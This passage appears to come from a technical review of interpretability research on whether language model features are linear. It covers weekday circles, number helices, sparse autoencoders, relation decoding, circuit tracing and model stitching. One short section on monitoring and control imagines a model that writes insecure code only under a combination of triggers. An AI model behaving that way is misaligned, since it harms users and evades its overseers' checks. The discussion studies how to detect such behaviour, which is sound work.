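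*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that don't occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle can't be reduced to two separate features in this way, because its two coordinates always occur together and constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

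### Does the model use the circle?

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the later layers do not use. To test this, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. On similar prompts about months, Mistral completed 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 143.

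The experimenters then moved the starting day's activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. The circle's plane therefore contains the information about the day that later layers use. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so the circle alone isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

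A model can read the day from the circle without computing the answer by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

Their best evidence comes from moving part of an activation between prompts. When they took the part that stores the August question's result at layer 18 and put it into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. Putting the sum from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". On month questions, such transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

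The model computed the right sum even for some questions it got wrong. When it incorrectly answered month questions like "twenty months after October", the transferred activation still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. At the end of the prompt, where the model does the addition, the circle of answers appeared only around layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum.

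These findings are compatible with the earlier experiment. The circle encodes the month the question starts from, and changing it changes the number that enters the addition. But if Feucht and colleagues are right, Llama 3.1 doesn't get the answer by rotating one month into another, even though the circle would make that possible.

### A ring or seven spokes?

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle of weekdays, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggests that the circle represents time continuously, so the points between two days also have meaning.

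Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance outside the weekday plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction.

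Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. The effect was smallest along the seven lines that run outward from the centre of the ring through each day, and larger between them. As they moved an early activation around the ring, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days. This doesn't contradict the smooth steering results from other experiments, because they also found a smoother response when they intervened close to the output.

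When sentences expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday", the activations stayed close to one day's spoke or the other and moved inward. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius as the sentence went from certainty to an even split. If the activation were half of each day's vector, it would lie in the gap midway between the two spokes, at 62% of the usual distance from the centre.

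This suggests that the weekday circle may instead consist of seven single directions in a plane, like the three directions at 120 degrees but closer together, with the distance from the centre showing how confident the model is. The activation would then still be a sum of single directions, though neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and interfere strongly. A list of seven unrelated features would still omit the information in their order around the circle.

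Gupta and colleagues caution that the days of the week take only seven separate values, so a continuous concept like colour might behave differently. They also note that the words for the days contribute a lot to the pattern of sensitivity but don't fully explain it. They add that nobody is sure why real activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity.

### Numbers and other curves

A helix combines a line with a circle. For a number n and a circle with period T, its coordinates are

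(n, cos(360n/T)°, sin(360n/T)°).

With T = 10, going from 7 to 8 turns the circular part by 36 degrees, so the vector for adding one depends on the starting number. Going from 7 to 17 turns the circular part through a full circle, back to where it started, so adding ten always moves the point by the same vector along the line.

According to Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found spiral representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 in experiments on two-digit addition. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1. All these periods divide 100, so two numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every circle. This is consistent with the model sometimes answering 114 instead of 14 in their transfers, perhaps because sums about months are too small to require representing the hundreds.

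To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues learned them from addition problems, then moved activations around them in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the circular coordinates of 7 to those of 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. The answers generally moved to the intended target, which is good evidence that the circles take part in the calculation. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and they conclude that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation.

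Open-ended quantities can lie on a curve with two ends. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and others found such curves in language models for quantities like the number of characters on the current line. A curve is better than a straight line for recognising exact values, because no single threshold on a straight line separates 42 from both 41 and 43. If the curve bends the same way throughout, a flat boundary can separate 42 from all the other points. A flat boundary can also separate each day of the week from the others on their circle. The dot product of an activation with Thursday's direction is 1 for Thursday but at most 0.62 for any other day, so a linear readout with a threshold of 0.8 can detect Thursday.

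A model may not use a curve that appears in its activations. To test this for the curve that represents character counts, researchers can move an activation along it and check whether the model breaks the line earlier or later.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as another dimension. Moving activations between typical values changed the model's answers smoothly, for instance when it named colours from their numerical codes.

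### Adding curves together

The additive formula can accommodate these shapes if we let each feature have several dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues write the activation as

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where m₁ is the current value of a concept, such as Tuesday, and f₁ gives the corresponding point on its curve or surface. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the original formula. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that networks satisfy the new one, which they use as a case in which they can prove theorems.

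The question for Millidge is then whether changing the day has the same effect whatever else the text contains. Gupta and colleagues tested this directly on almost 50,000 passages of 16 tokens from the web, each ending with a weekday. They used about a third of the passages to find the weekday plane and analysed the rest. The activations for a given day were widely scattered. They typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

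For each passage, Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final weekday with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This left seven clear clusters, and the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. Most of the scatter had therefore come from the preceding text, which moved all seven days by the same vector without rotating their circle, as expected if the circle and the context add. In their other experiment, the clock times also added to the days in almost separate dimensions, with the main direction for the hour at 88 degrees to the weekday plane.

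The result covers only the encoder and one well-studied feature, and some scatter remains after the subtraction. But it is better evidence of additivity than a high cosine similarity between displacements, because the test also detects differences in length.

The experiment on uncertainty suggests that the model doesn't represent "perhaps Monday, perhaps Wednesday" by averaging the two days. This is compatible with the additive formula with several dimensions, which assigns only one value to each feature, but it means that ordinary vector algebra may not work for combining values of the same feature.

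By Olah's criterion, described earlier, a circle can therefore count as linear. Although it needs two dimensions, we can add it to other features and weaken it by moving its points towards the centre. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* now takes much the same position. An earlier version was titled "Not all language model features are linear", and the paper was revised in response to the discussion it provoked, to distinguish nonlinear features from features with several dimensions. A footnote in the current version describes the circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace.

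Modell and colleagues go further in treating shape as part of the feature. Their 2025 theory, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, relates the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept. If distances along a curve reflect how similar two colours or two dates are, a list of directions would leave out those similarities, which the network represents.

A version of the linear view that doesn't limit the number of dimensions per feature rules out very little. Any seven points fit into a six-dimensional space, so finding the seven days of the week in some small subspace would not be a discovery. The circle is informative because it needs only two dimensions, keeps the days in order and moves as a whole when the context changes.

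### How autoencoders break up a curve

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curved feature without showing that it is curved. If three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, we can reach any point in the plane using positive multiples of one or two of them. The same three directions could therefore represent three separate features or a single circle, and we can't tell which from the quality of the reconstruction.

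Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an autoencoder can cover a curve. In capture, it uses a small group of directions together for every point. In tiling, it gives each stretch of the curve its own direction. In tests on artificial activations with known curves, the result depended on how many directions the autoencoder could use at once. Capture was best at about four. With fewer, the curves broke into pieces, and with many more, redundant directions became active together and no longer had a clear role. Autoencoders trained on real models tended to mix capture and tiling.

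Curved concepts could explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features, since they may have divided the same curve in different places. They could also explain some failures of steering, because strengthening one direction pushes the activation away from the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues interpret many negative results about sparse autoencoders as a mismatch between single directions and curved concepts. But Korznikov and colleagues found that most of their autoencoders also failed on artificial data whose features really were single directions, so curvature can't be the whole explanation.

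Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover whole curves by looking for groups of directions that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On the artificial data, this method reconstructed the known shapes without labels. It is more promising than looking only for directions with high cosine similarity, because directions that cover opposite sides of a circle can belong to the same feature.

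### A code that breaks scaling

Some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry all their information forward in a single state, depart further from the linear view. In 2024, Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to store and generate sequences, and found that the networks encoded a token's position by magnitude, in layers like those of an onion.

A simplified version stores a two-letter sequence in two numbers, using (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The first letter enters the sum at full size and the second at one-tenth:

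AA = (1.1, 0)
AB = (1, 0.1)
BA = (0.1, 1)
BB = (0, 1.1)

Changing the second letter from A to B always adds (−0.1, 0.1), so the feature has a constant displacement. But all four points lie on one line, in the order AA, AB, BA, BB. The second letter alternates along this line, so no flat boundary can separate the sequences that end in A from those that end in B. To read the second letter, a network has to identify the first and subtract its contribution.

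Scaling also fails. Multiplying the first letter's vector by one-tenth gives the same letter in second place, not a weaker version of it. In this code, a vector's direction encodes which letter is present, and its length encodes the letter's position. The length therefore can't also represent intensity, which Millidge's conjecture requires it to do.

A recurrent network has to generate the sequence from its state, so if that state stores positions only by magnitude, the network must be using magnitude to generate the sequence. This makes the study a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis still fails if each feature is given more dimensions, because the letters in every position share the same directions.

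Vaintrob's *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression* proposes a more cautious version of the linear view, in which features occupy separate low-dimensional subspaces and a network processes them nonlinearly, one at a time or in small groups. He calls this much weaker than the claim that every feature has a single direction, and says that it agrees with every toy algorithm discovered so far. The days of the week fit this description well, but the onion-like code conflicts with this version too, because its positions have no separate subspaces.

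It is less clear how much this matters for large language models. Attention reduces the need for a transformer to pack a whole sequence into one vector. In Lee and colleagues' list of counterexamples, the onion-like code appears only in a recurrent network, and most of the transformer examples are circles and spirals.

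## Does a linear latent space explain how a network computes?

A linear latent space would explain how a network stores its intermediate results, but not how it computes them. Millidge's conjecture doesn't limit what the encoder and decoder do. Even if every feature had a direction and the directions added perfectly, the network would still have to compute which features an input has and which output should follow.

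Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 adds ordinary numbers, even though its circular representation of the months suggests rotation. A representation can therefore be misleading about how a network computes.

### Exactly one of two features

Suppose that a latent vector is the sum of a vector a for feature A and a vector b for feature B, and that each feature is either present or absent. The four possible vectors are 0, a, b and a + b. A later layer needs to know whether exactly one of the features is present. To give the answer, a linear readout w · z + c would have to satisfy

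c ≤ 0 (neither),
w · a + c > 0 (only A),
w · b + c > 0 (only B),
w · a + w · b + c ≤ 0 (both).

Adding the second and third lines gives w · a + w · b + 2c > 0, while adding the first and fourth gives w · a + w · b + 2c ≤ 0. No readout can do both, although the code is perfectly linear. A nonlinear step has to compute the answer first, and two neurons are enough:

ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A),

where A and B now stand for the strengths of the two features. The result is 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. The network can store it along a new direction x, and later layers can then read it linearly.

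We can't tell from the directions a, b and x which method the network used. The formula ReLU(A + B) − 2 ReLU(A + B − 1) gives the same four answers as the first formula, but when both features are at half strength, it gives 1 instead of 0.

The new feature also interferes with the test for additivity. The four vectors are now 0, a + x, b + x and a + b. If we measure the displacement for A on an input without B and add it to an input with only B, we get a + b + 2x instead of a + b. This vector encodes that both features are present, but also that exactly one is present, at double strength. Every activation is still a sum of feature vectors, but no counterfactual pair can differ in A alone, because changing A always changes the third feature too. We should expect simple displacements to add less reliably as a network computes more such combinations.

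### One matrix for each relation

The nonlinear part might still be small. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests this on factual recall. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", many layers of attention and feed-forward computation lie between the activation for "Miles Davis" and the word "trumpet". The paper tests whether one matrix per relation could replace these layers.

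Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, and F(s) the final activation from which the model reads its answer. They computed the derivatives of F for eight examples of a relation, averaged them into a matrix W, and approximated F by

F(s) ≈ βWs + b,

where b is a constant vector and β is a number that they fixed once for each model. They then applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether its most likely token matched the model's.

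They tried 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model on a majority of subjects. It gave the right capital for 84% to 87% of countries, depending on the wording of the prompt, and the right superlative for over 90% of adjectives. It gave the right occupation for 41% to 46% of people. No linear method they tried gave the right chief executive for more than 6% of companies, although GPT-J itself got 69 of them right. Lee and colleagues list this relation among those for which a later study also found no linear representation, in GPT-J and another model.

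Even the successful relations aren't strictly linear. If they were, β would be 1, but the formula matched the model in 43% of cases on average with β = 1 and in 59% with β = 2.25, the value they chose for GPT-J. When they compared pairs of subjects for four relations, the final activation changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as the derivatives predicted. They point out that the model rescales activations, so the derivatives may give the right direction of change but the wrong size. The plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found would have a similar effect, because a slope measured on one plateau misses the jump to the next.

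The same method worked poorly on the vector that the model first assigns to the subject's name. The early layers have to add facts about Miles Davis to the activation before a matrix can extract "trumpet". Those layers must look up his instrument, because nobody can derive it from the spelling of his name. The matrix describes only how the model reads the fact afterwards, so it doesn't explain the lookup.

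Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this interpretation in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They repeated the test on 28 relations in OLMo 3, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, and again found large differences between relations, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then adapted the Jacobian lens to show what the model is ready to output about an entity after the neutral phrase "is known for". The lens uses no information about the relation. Linear formulas tended to work better for relations where the lens ranked the model's answers higher (rank correlation 0.74). "Paris" is already prominent in the activation for France, so a matrix can extract it easily, while a person's father is rarely prominent in the activation for that person.

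The exceptions show that a high score can be cheap. Names aren't known for their gender, but the formula did well on gender because there are only two answers to choose from. It also did better on people's universities than the lens predicted, partly because the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and only the first token counts. (How often a subject and its answer occur together in the training data matters too.)

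Each relation needs its own matrix, and the network has to select the right one. Rohweder and colleagues cite a study of a one-layer network in which a subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a small nonlinear network picks out the requested attribute. This selection can look linear when the question is fixed, but it can't be linear across questions because the same subject vector has to yield "Paris" for one question and "euro" for another.

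### Are the layers themselves nearly linear?

A stronger claim is that a single matrix can closely approximate each layer for all inputs. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) collected the activations before and after each layer of several language models and fitted a matrix to predict the second set from the first. The matrix predicted about 99% of the variance.

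Most of that figure may come from the residual connection. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the vectors the layers add are short compared with the residual stream. If a layer adds a vector one-tenth as long as its input, and no matrix can predict any of that vector, the best matrix just copies the input. It misses only about 1% of the variance, so the score is 0.99 even though everything the layer did was nonlinear. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the input and scored only the addition, the score fell considerably.

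Small unpredictable additions also accumulate. After 32 such layers, a matrix applied to the first activation would miss about 27% of the variance in the last one, and the missing part may well contain the answer. Razzhigaev and colleagues similarly note that blocks which seem linear can combine into a nonlinear result. They also found that the linearity score for the whole stream gradually falls during pretraining.

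*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving out the residual connection. Whipp, an independent researcher, took the feed-forward part of each layer in three small models and calculated exactly how much of the variance in its output the best linear map predicts. In GPT-2, the figure was 99.6% for the third block but only 22% for the ninth. In Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function, it ranged from 45% to 99%. The differences must therefore come from training rather than architecture.

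Whipp also replaced blocks in the running models with the linear maps and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Replacing GPT-2's second block raised perplexity by 1.1, and replacing Pythia's raised it by 63. The share of variance a linear map explains does not reliably predict the increase. In a later block of GPT-2, the map explained only 67% of the variance and raised perplexity by 5.5, while in the corresponding block of Pythia it explained 86% and raised perplexity by 12.

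The nonlinear remainder would be easy to describe if it consisted of a few simple products, such as "A and B". Whipp added 16 such products to the linear map, and they usually recovered less than one percentage point of the variance. This result rules out only a very simple remainder, because a block with thousands of neurons can compute far more than 16 combinations.

### A different matrix for every input

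*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports much higher accuracy. For a given text, Golden constructs matrices that turn the model's input vectors into its final activation with a relative error of about one in a million. The method works on models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The construction relies on the form of the nonlinear functions. A common one, called Swish, multiplies a number by a factor that depends on the number itself:

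Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x).

For x = 2 the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. If we freeze the factor at 0.88, the function becomes multiplication by 0.88, which is linear and gives exactly the same output for x = 2. But for x = −2, the frozen version gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. Golden freezes the corresponding factors throughout the network, including the weights that attention gives to each position, which leaves a product of matrices.

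For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) turns x into y, so high accuracy at one input is not evidence of linearity. The frozen matrices also get small changes in the input wrong. Near x = 2, Swish rises by 1.09 for each unit of x, while its frozen version rises by 0.88. Golden acknowledges that his matrices fail in the immediate neighbourhood of the input and that every new text needs new ones, so "locally linear" in the paper's title is misleading.

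The two neurons that detect "exactly one of A and B" show the difference. When only A is present, the first neuron is active and the network computes A − B. When only B is present, it computes B − A. Both formulas are linear and correct for their own input, but A − B gives −1 when only B is present, where the answer should be 1. The network solves the problem by switching between the formulas, so an account that starts after the switch leaves out how the network chooses the right one, which is what needed explaining.

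Golden's matrices can still be informative about a single prediction, because he derives them from the network's weights instead of choosing them freely. They have very low rank, so they respond to only a few directions in the input. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", several of these directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge", and to plausible continuations, such as "most".

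### Tracing a computation through features

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues also hold part of the network fixed, but they try to keep the nonlinear steps visible. Their method, developed at Anthropic, replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, becomes active if the reading exceeds a threshold, and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.

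To study one prompt, they run the original model and freeze two things at the values they had in that run: the attention pattern and the numbers used for rescaling activations. The reading of each feature is then an exact sum,

reading = strength₁ × weight₁ + strength₂ × weight₂ + …,

with one term for each earlier feature or input token, plus terms for errors. They draw the features and their contributions as a graph and remove the unimportant parts.

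In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 contains several parallel paths. One feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Other features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and promote answers in the right range. Together they favour 95. The threshold is the nonlinear step. It keeps the "6 and 9" feature inactive when only one of the digits matches. For a fixed prompt, the graph shows which features passed their thresholds and what pushed them over, which makes it a much more useful explanation than a single matrix.

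The transcoder only imitates the model, though. The largest version for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, and with it the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The reconstruction error for the feed-forward outputs was about 11.5% in this model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and such errors can compound from layer to layer.

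For the graph of a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back as error terms, so the output matches exactly. As with Golden's matrices, the match is guaranteed, so it proves nothing. The error terms have no inputs, so the graph can't explain where they come from. Sometimes they hide nearly all of the computation, as when a user asked for malware in garbled spelling and Claude refused. Almost all the active parts of that graph on the garbled words were error terms.

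A better test is to change some features and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In layers further on, the predictions were much worse, especially for the size of the effect. The graphs still helped identify which features influence which others, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence and the measured effect of switching a feature off.

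Freezing attention leaves out a different part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which is that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose option B because a feature marked it as correct, but omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

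Linear features don't remove this difficulty. Attention compares two positions by multiplying their activations:

score = (Qh₁) · (Kh₂),

where Q and K are matrices. If h₁ and h₂ are each a sum of 88 features, the average number active in the 18-layer model, the score is a sum of 7,744 products. Directions tell us what the terms are, but an explanation has to find the few pairs that matter. The graphs also omit inactive features, although suppressing a feature can be the crucial step. Claude declines to answer questions about unknown people partly because nothing has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

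According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method, and Anthropic has released tools that work on small open models. Newer work on linear approximations is less exact but more general. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) argues that derivatives from a single prompt mix the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in one text, which is why the Jacobian lens averages over many texts. The lens used by Rohweder and colleagues averages over entities of one type. Both lenses apply to new inputs and show what a model has represented, but they don't trace the steps that produced it.

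### Are good coordinates enough?

Someone who wants to monitor or steer a network could reply that how it computes matters little. We can run the early layers, read or change the latent vector, and run the remaining layers without understanding either half.

The experiments on relations support this reply. Hernandez and colleagues also used their matrices in reverse, to change the model's answers. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final activation o for "trumpet" and the final activation o′ for "guitar", which they got by asking about Cat Stevens, and calculated

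change in s = W†(o′ − o),

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. They added the result to the activation for Miles Davis and let the model continue. Such edits produced the intended answer in 81% of cases on average, although the linear formula predicted the model's own answers in only 59%. The edited activation passes through the model's real decoder, which can probably tolerate an imprecise edit. The comparison flatters the edits somewhat, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the form of the inverse that made them work best.

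The same matrices can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't express. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked the model to complete the statement again. The true answer was the model's first choice in 2% of cases. But when they applied the relation's matrix to the model's representation of the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and was among the top three in 71%. This is a modest version of the lie detector that Millidge hoped for, and it works without an explanation of how GPT-J stores geography.

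If we can name and locate a feature, good coordinates give us much of what we need for monitoring and control. They help less when the latent vector doesn't contain the relevant result yet. For example, a matrix applied to the activation for a company would not recover the name of its chief executive, even though the model later names that person correctly. We could look in a later layer, but by then the model may be about to produce its answer, which leaves less time to intervene.

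Predicting how a network will behave on untested inputs is harder still. Suppose a model writes insecure code when a request is urgent or comes from a stranger, but not both. Early layers might represent each condition along its own direction, and both directions could pass every test of linearity. Knowing both directions would not let us predict the insecure code, because it depends on a rule that combines them. To find that rule, we would have to test the right combination of inputs by chance or examine the nonlinear step that computes it.

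## Why would training produce a linear latent space?

Nothing in the usual training of a language model asks for features with directions. The most direct reason to expect them is softmax, the formula that turns the output layer's scores into probabilities. As in Park and colleagues' proof, the log-odds of two tokens a and b depend only on the last activation h (after the model's final rescaling) and the tokens' vectors in the unembedding, u(a) and u(b):

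log [P(a) / P(b)] = h · (u(a) − u(b)).

If we add a vector v to h, these log-odds change by v · (u(a) − u(b)). This change doesn't depend on h, so it is the same in every context. Suppose a and b are the only plausible tokens and the shift is 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A probability of 0.10 for a then rises to 0.45, and a probability of 0.90 rises to 0.985. If another vector shifts the log-odds by 1, adding both vectors shifts them by 3.

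The last step of the decoder handles sums as Millidge's view requires, but the encoder could still place contexts that call for "king" and contexts that call for "queen" at unrelated points, with no common displacement between them. Whether it does so depends on the probabilities that the model has to produce. Suppose that changing one feature of a text changes all the log-odds by fixed amounts, whatever else the text contains. Then the dot product of the displacement in h with each difference u(a) − u(b) is also fixed. If these differences span the whole space, their dot products with the displacement determine it uniquely, so it must be constant. If the changes in log-odds instead vary with the rest of the text, the displacement must vary too.

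### How gradient descent lines up directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems of this kind for a simplified language. In this language, each token stands for a complete set of yes-or-no answers about a list of concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context settles some of these answers and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

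One theorem concerns differences between token vectors, such as u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man). Suppose the model gives the feminine word the same odds against the masculine one for every such pair and in every context that leaves gender open. Then the differences all have the same dot product with the activations for those contexts, so they are identical within the subspace that these activations span. The condition holds if gender is independent of every other concept. It often fails in real text, since the odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the country and the century, and Jiang and colleagues call it stringent.

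Their other argument uses contexts that do settle gender. After a context about a man, the feminine word should have a probability of zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the dot products. Let Δ be the feminine token vector minus the masculine one for some pair, f₁ the activation for a context that settles "female", and f₀ the activation for one that settles "male". The relevant part of the training loss is

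exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

Each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, adds a positive multiple of f₁ to Δ and subtracts a positive multiple of f₀. Since f₁ and f₀ are the same for every pair of words, all the differences end up growing in the same direction, and their random starting points matter less and less.

For example, let f₁ be (1, 0) and f₀ be (−1, 0), and let the differences for two word pairs start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Training changes only the first coordinate of each difference. When that coordinate reaches 3, the two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and when it reaches 10, the similarity is 0.98. The theorem guarantees perfect alignment only in the limit of infinite training, and convergence can be slow. With a small, constant learning rate, going from 3 to 10 in this example takes over a thousand times as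 long as going from 0 to 3.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that if training starts from a suitable point and adjusts the contexts' activations too, the difference f₁ − f₀ lines up with the token differences. A probe for gender and a steering vector for gender would then point the same way. This might explain why researchers can often use one as the other, even though Yao and colleagues showed that the function a network computes doesn't guarantee that this will work.

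These proofs leave out most of a network's structure. They treat activations and token vectors as table entries that training can adjust separately, and the gradient-descent theorems cover only contexts that settle a single concept. Jiang and colleagues dropped the second restriction in simulations of languages with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. The average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, they compared token differences with differences between the activations for the same passages in two languages. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with related token differences than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

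Their analysis also suggests how a single concept could end up with several directions. In an example with three concepts, training on only some kinds of context gave the second concept one direction when the first was present and another when it was absent. Training on a wider range of contexts separated the two concepts. If this carries over to real networks, the number of directions a feature gets may depend on how many combinations of features the training data contain. The vision models that had separate directions for "one more finger" and "one more dot" would fit this explanation, though Jiang and colleagues did not study such models.

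### Why separately trained models resemble each other

One possible explanation for why linear representations occur in so many models comes from identifiability, the study of how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations.

Suppose two language models have activations h and h′ with the same number of dimensions, d, and always predict the same probabilities. Their log-odds must then agree for every text. Choose d pairs of tokens, write the first model's differences u(a) − u(b) as the rows of a matrix D, and do the same for the second model to get D′. Then

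D h = D′ h′, so h = D⁻¹ D′ h′.

A single matrix converts one model's last activation into the other's for every possible text. The argument requires d token differences that span the space, so that D has an inverse. GPT-2 can easily meet this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

An invertible matrix preserves sums, multiples and parallel lines, so if a feature has a constant displacement in the last layer of one model, it has one in every model that makes the same predictions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to models with different numbers of dimensions and to token vectors that don't span the space. In that case, the matrix connects only the parts of the activations that affect the output, and linear properties of those parts still hold in all the equivalent models or in none. The rest of the activations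 can differ in any way.

The "none" case is a real possibility, since the theorem would still hold if every feature lay on a curve. Marconato and colleagues say that they explain why linear properties are widespread, not where they come from, and that even this explanation is incomplete. Researchers often see parallel differences in plots of whole activations, including the parts that the theorem does not constrain, so something else about training or architecture probably keeps those parts orderly.

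Real models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make almost identical predictions even though no linear map connects their representations. Suppose an image classifier places cats to the north in a plane, dogs to the east, cars to the south and trucks to the west. All activations have length 1, and each label has a vector of length 10 in the matching direction. A second classifier swaps dogs and cars. Both give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because cats and cars are opposite each other in the first and neighbours in the second. The classifiers differ only in which wrong labels they make more likely, and this hardly affects the usual measures of error.

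Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between real classifiers that sorted small photographs into ten classes about equally well. Language models may be less prone to it, because the data constrain more of the odds when most texts have several plausible next tokens. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks also had representations more similar to one another.

### Carrying features from one model to another

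Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested how well linear maps work between real language models. For a small and a large model from the same family, they fitted a matrix and a constant vector to predict the large model's activations from the small one's, and a second matrix and vector for the reverse direction. They could then run one model's early layers, convert the resulting activations, and run the other model's later layers on them. The table shows the average prediction loss, where lower is better.

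| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance. That is fair for GPT-2, where the combination of small and large predicts about as well as the small model alone, but generous for Gemma, where the combined model has a loss of 3.28 and the large model 2.36. At that loss, the combined model typically gives the correct token about 40% of the probability that the large model gives it.

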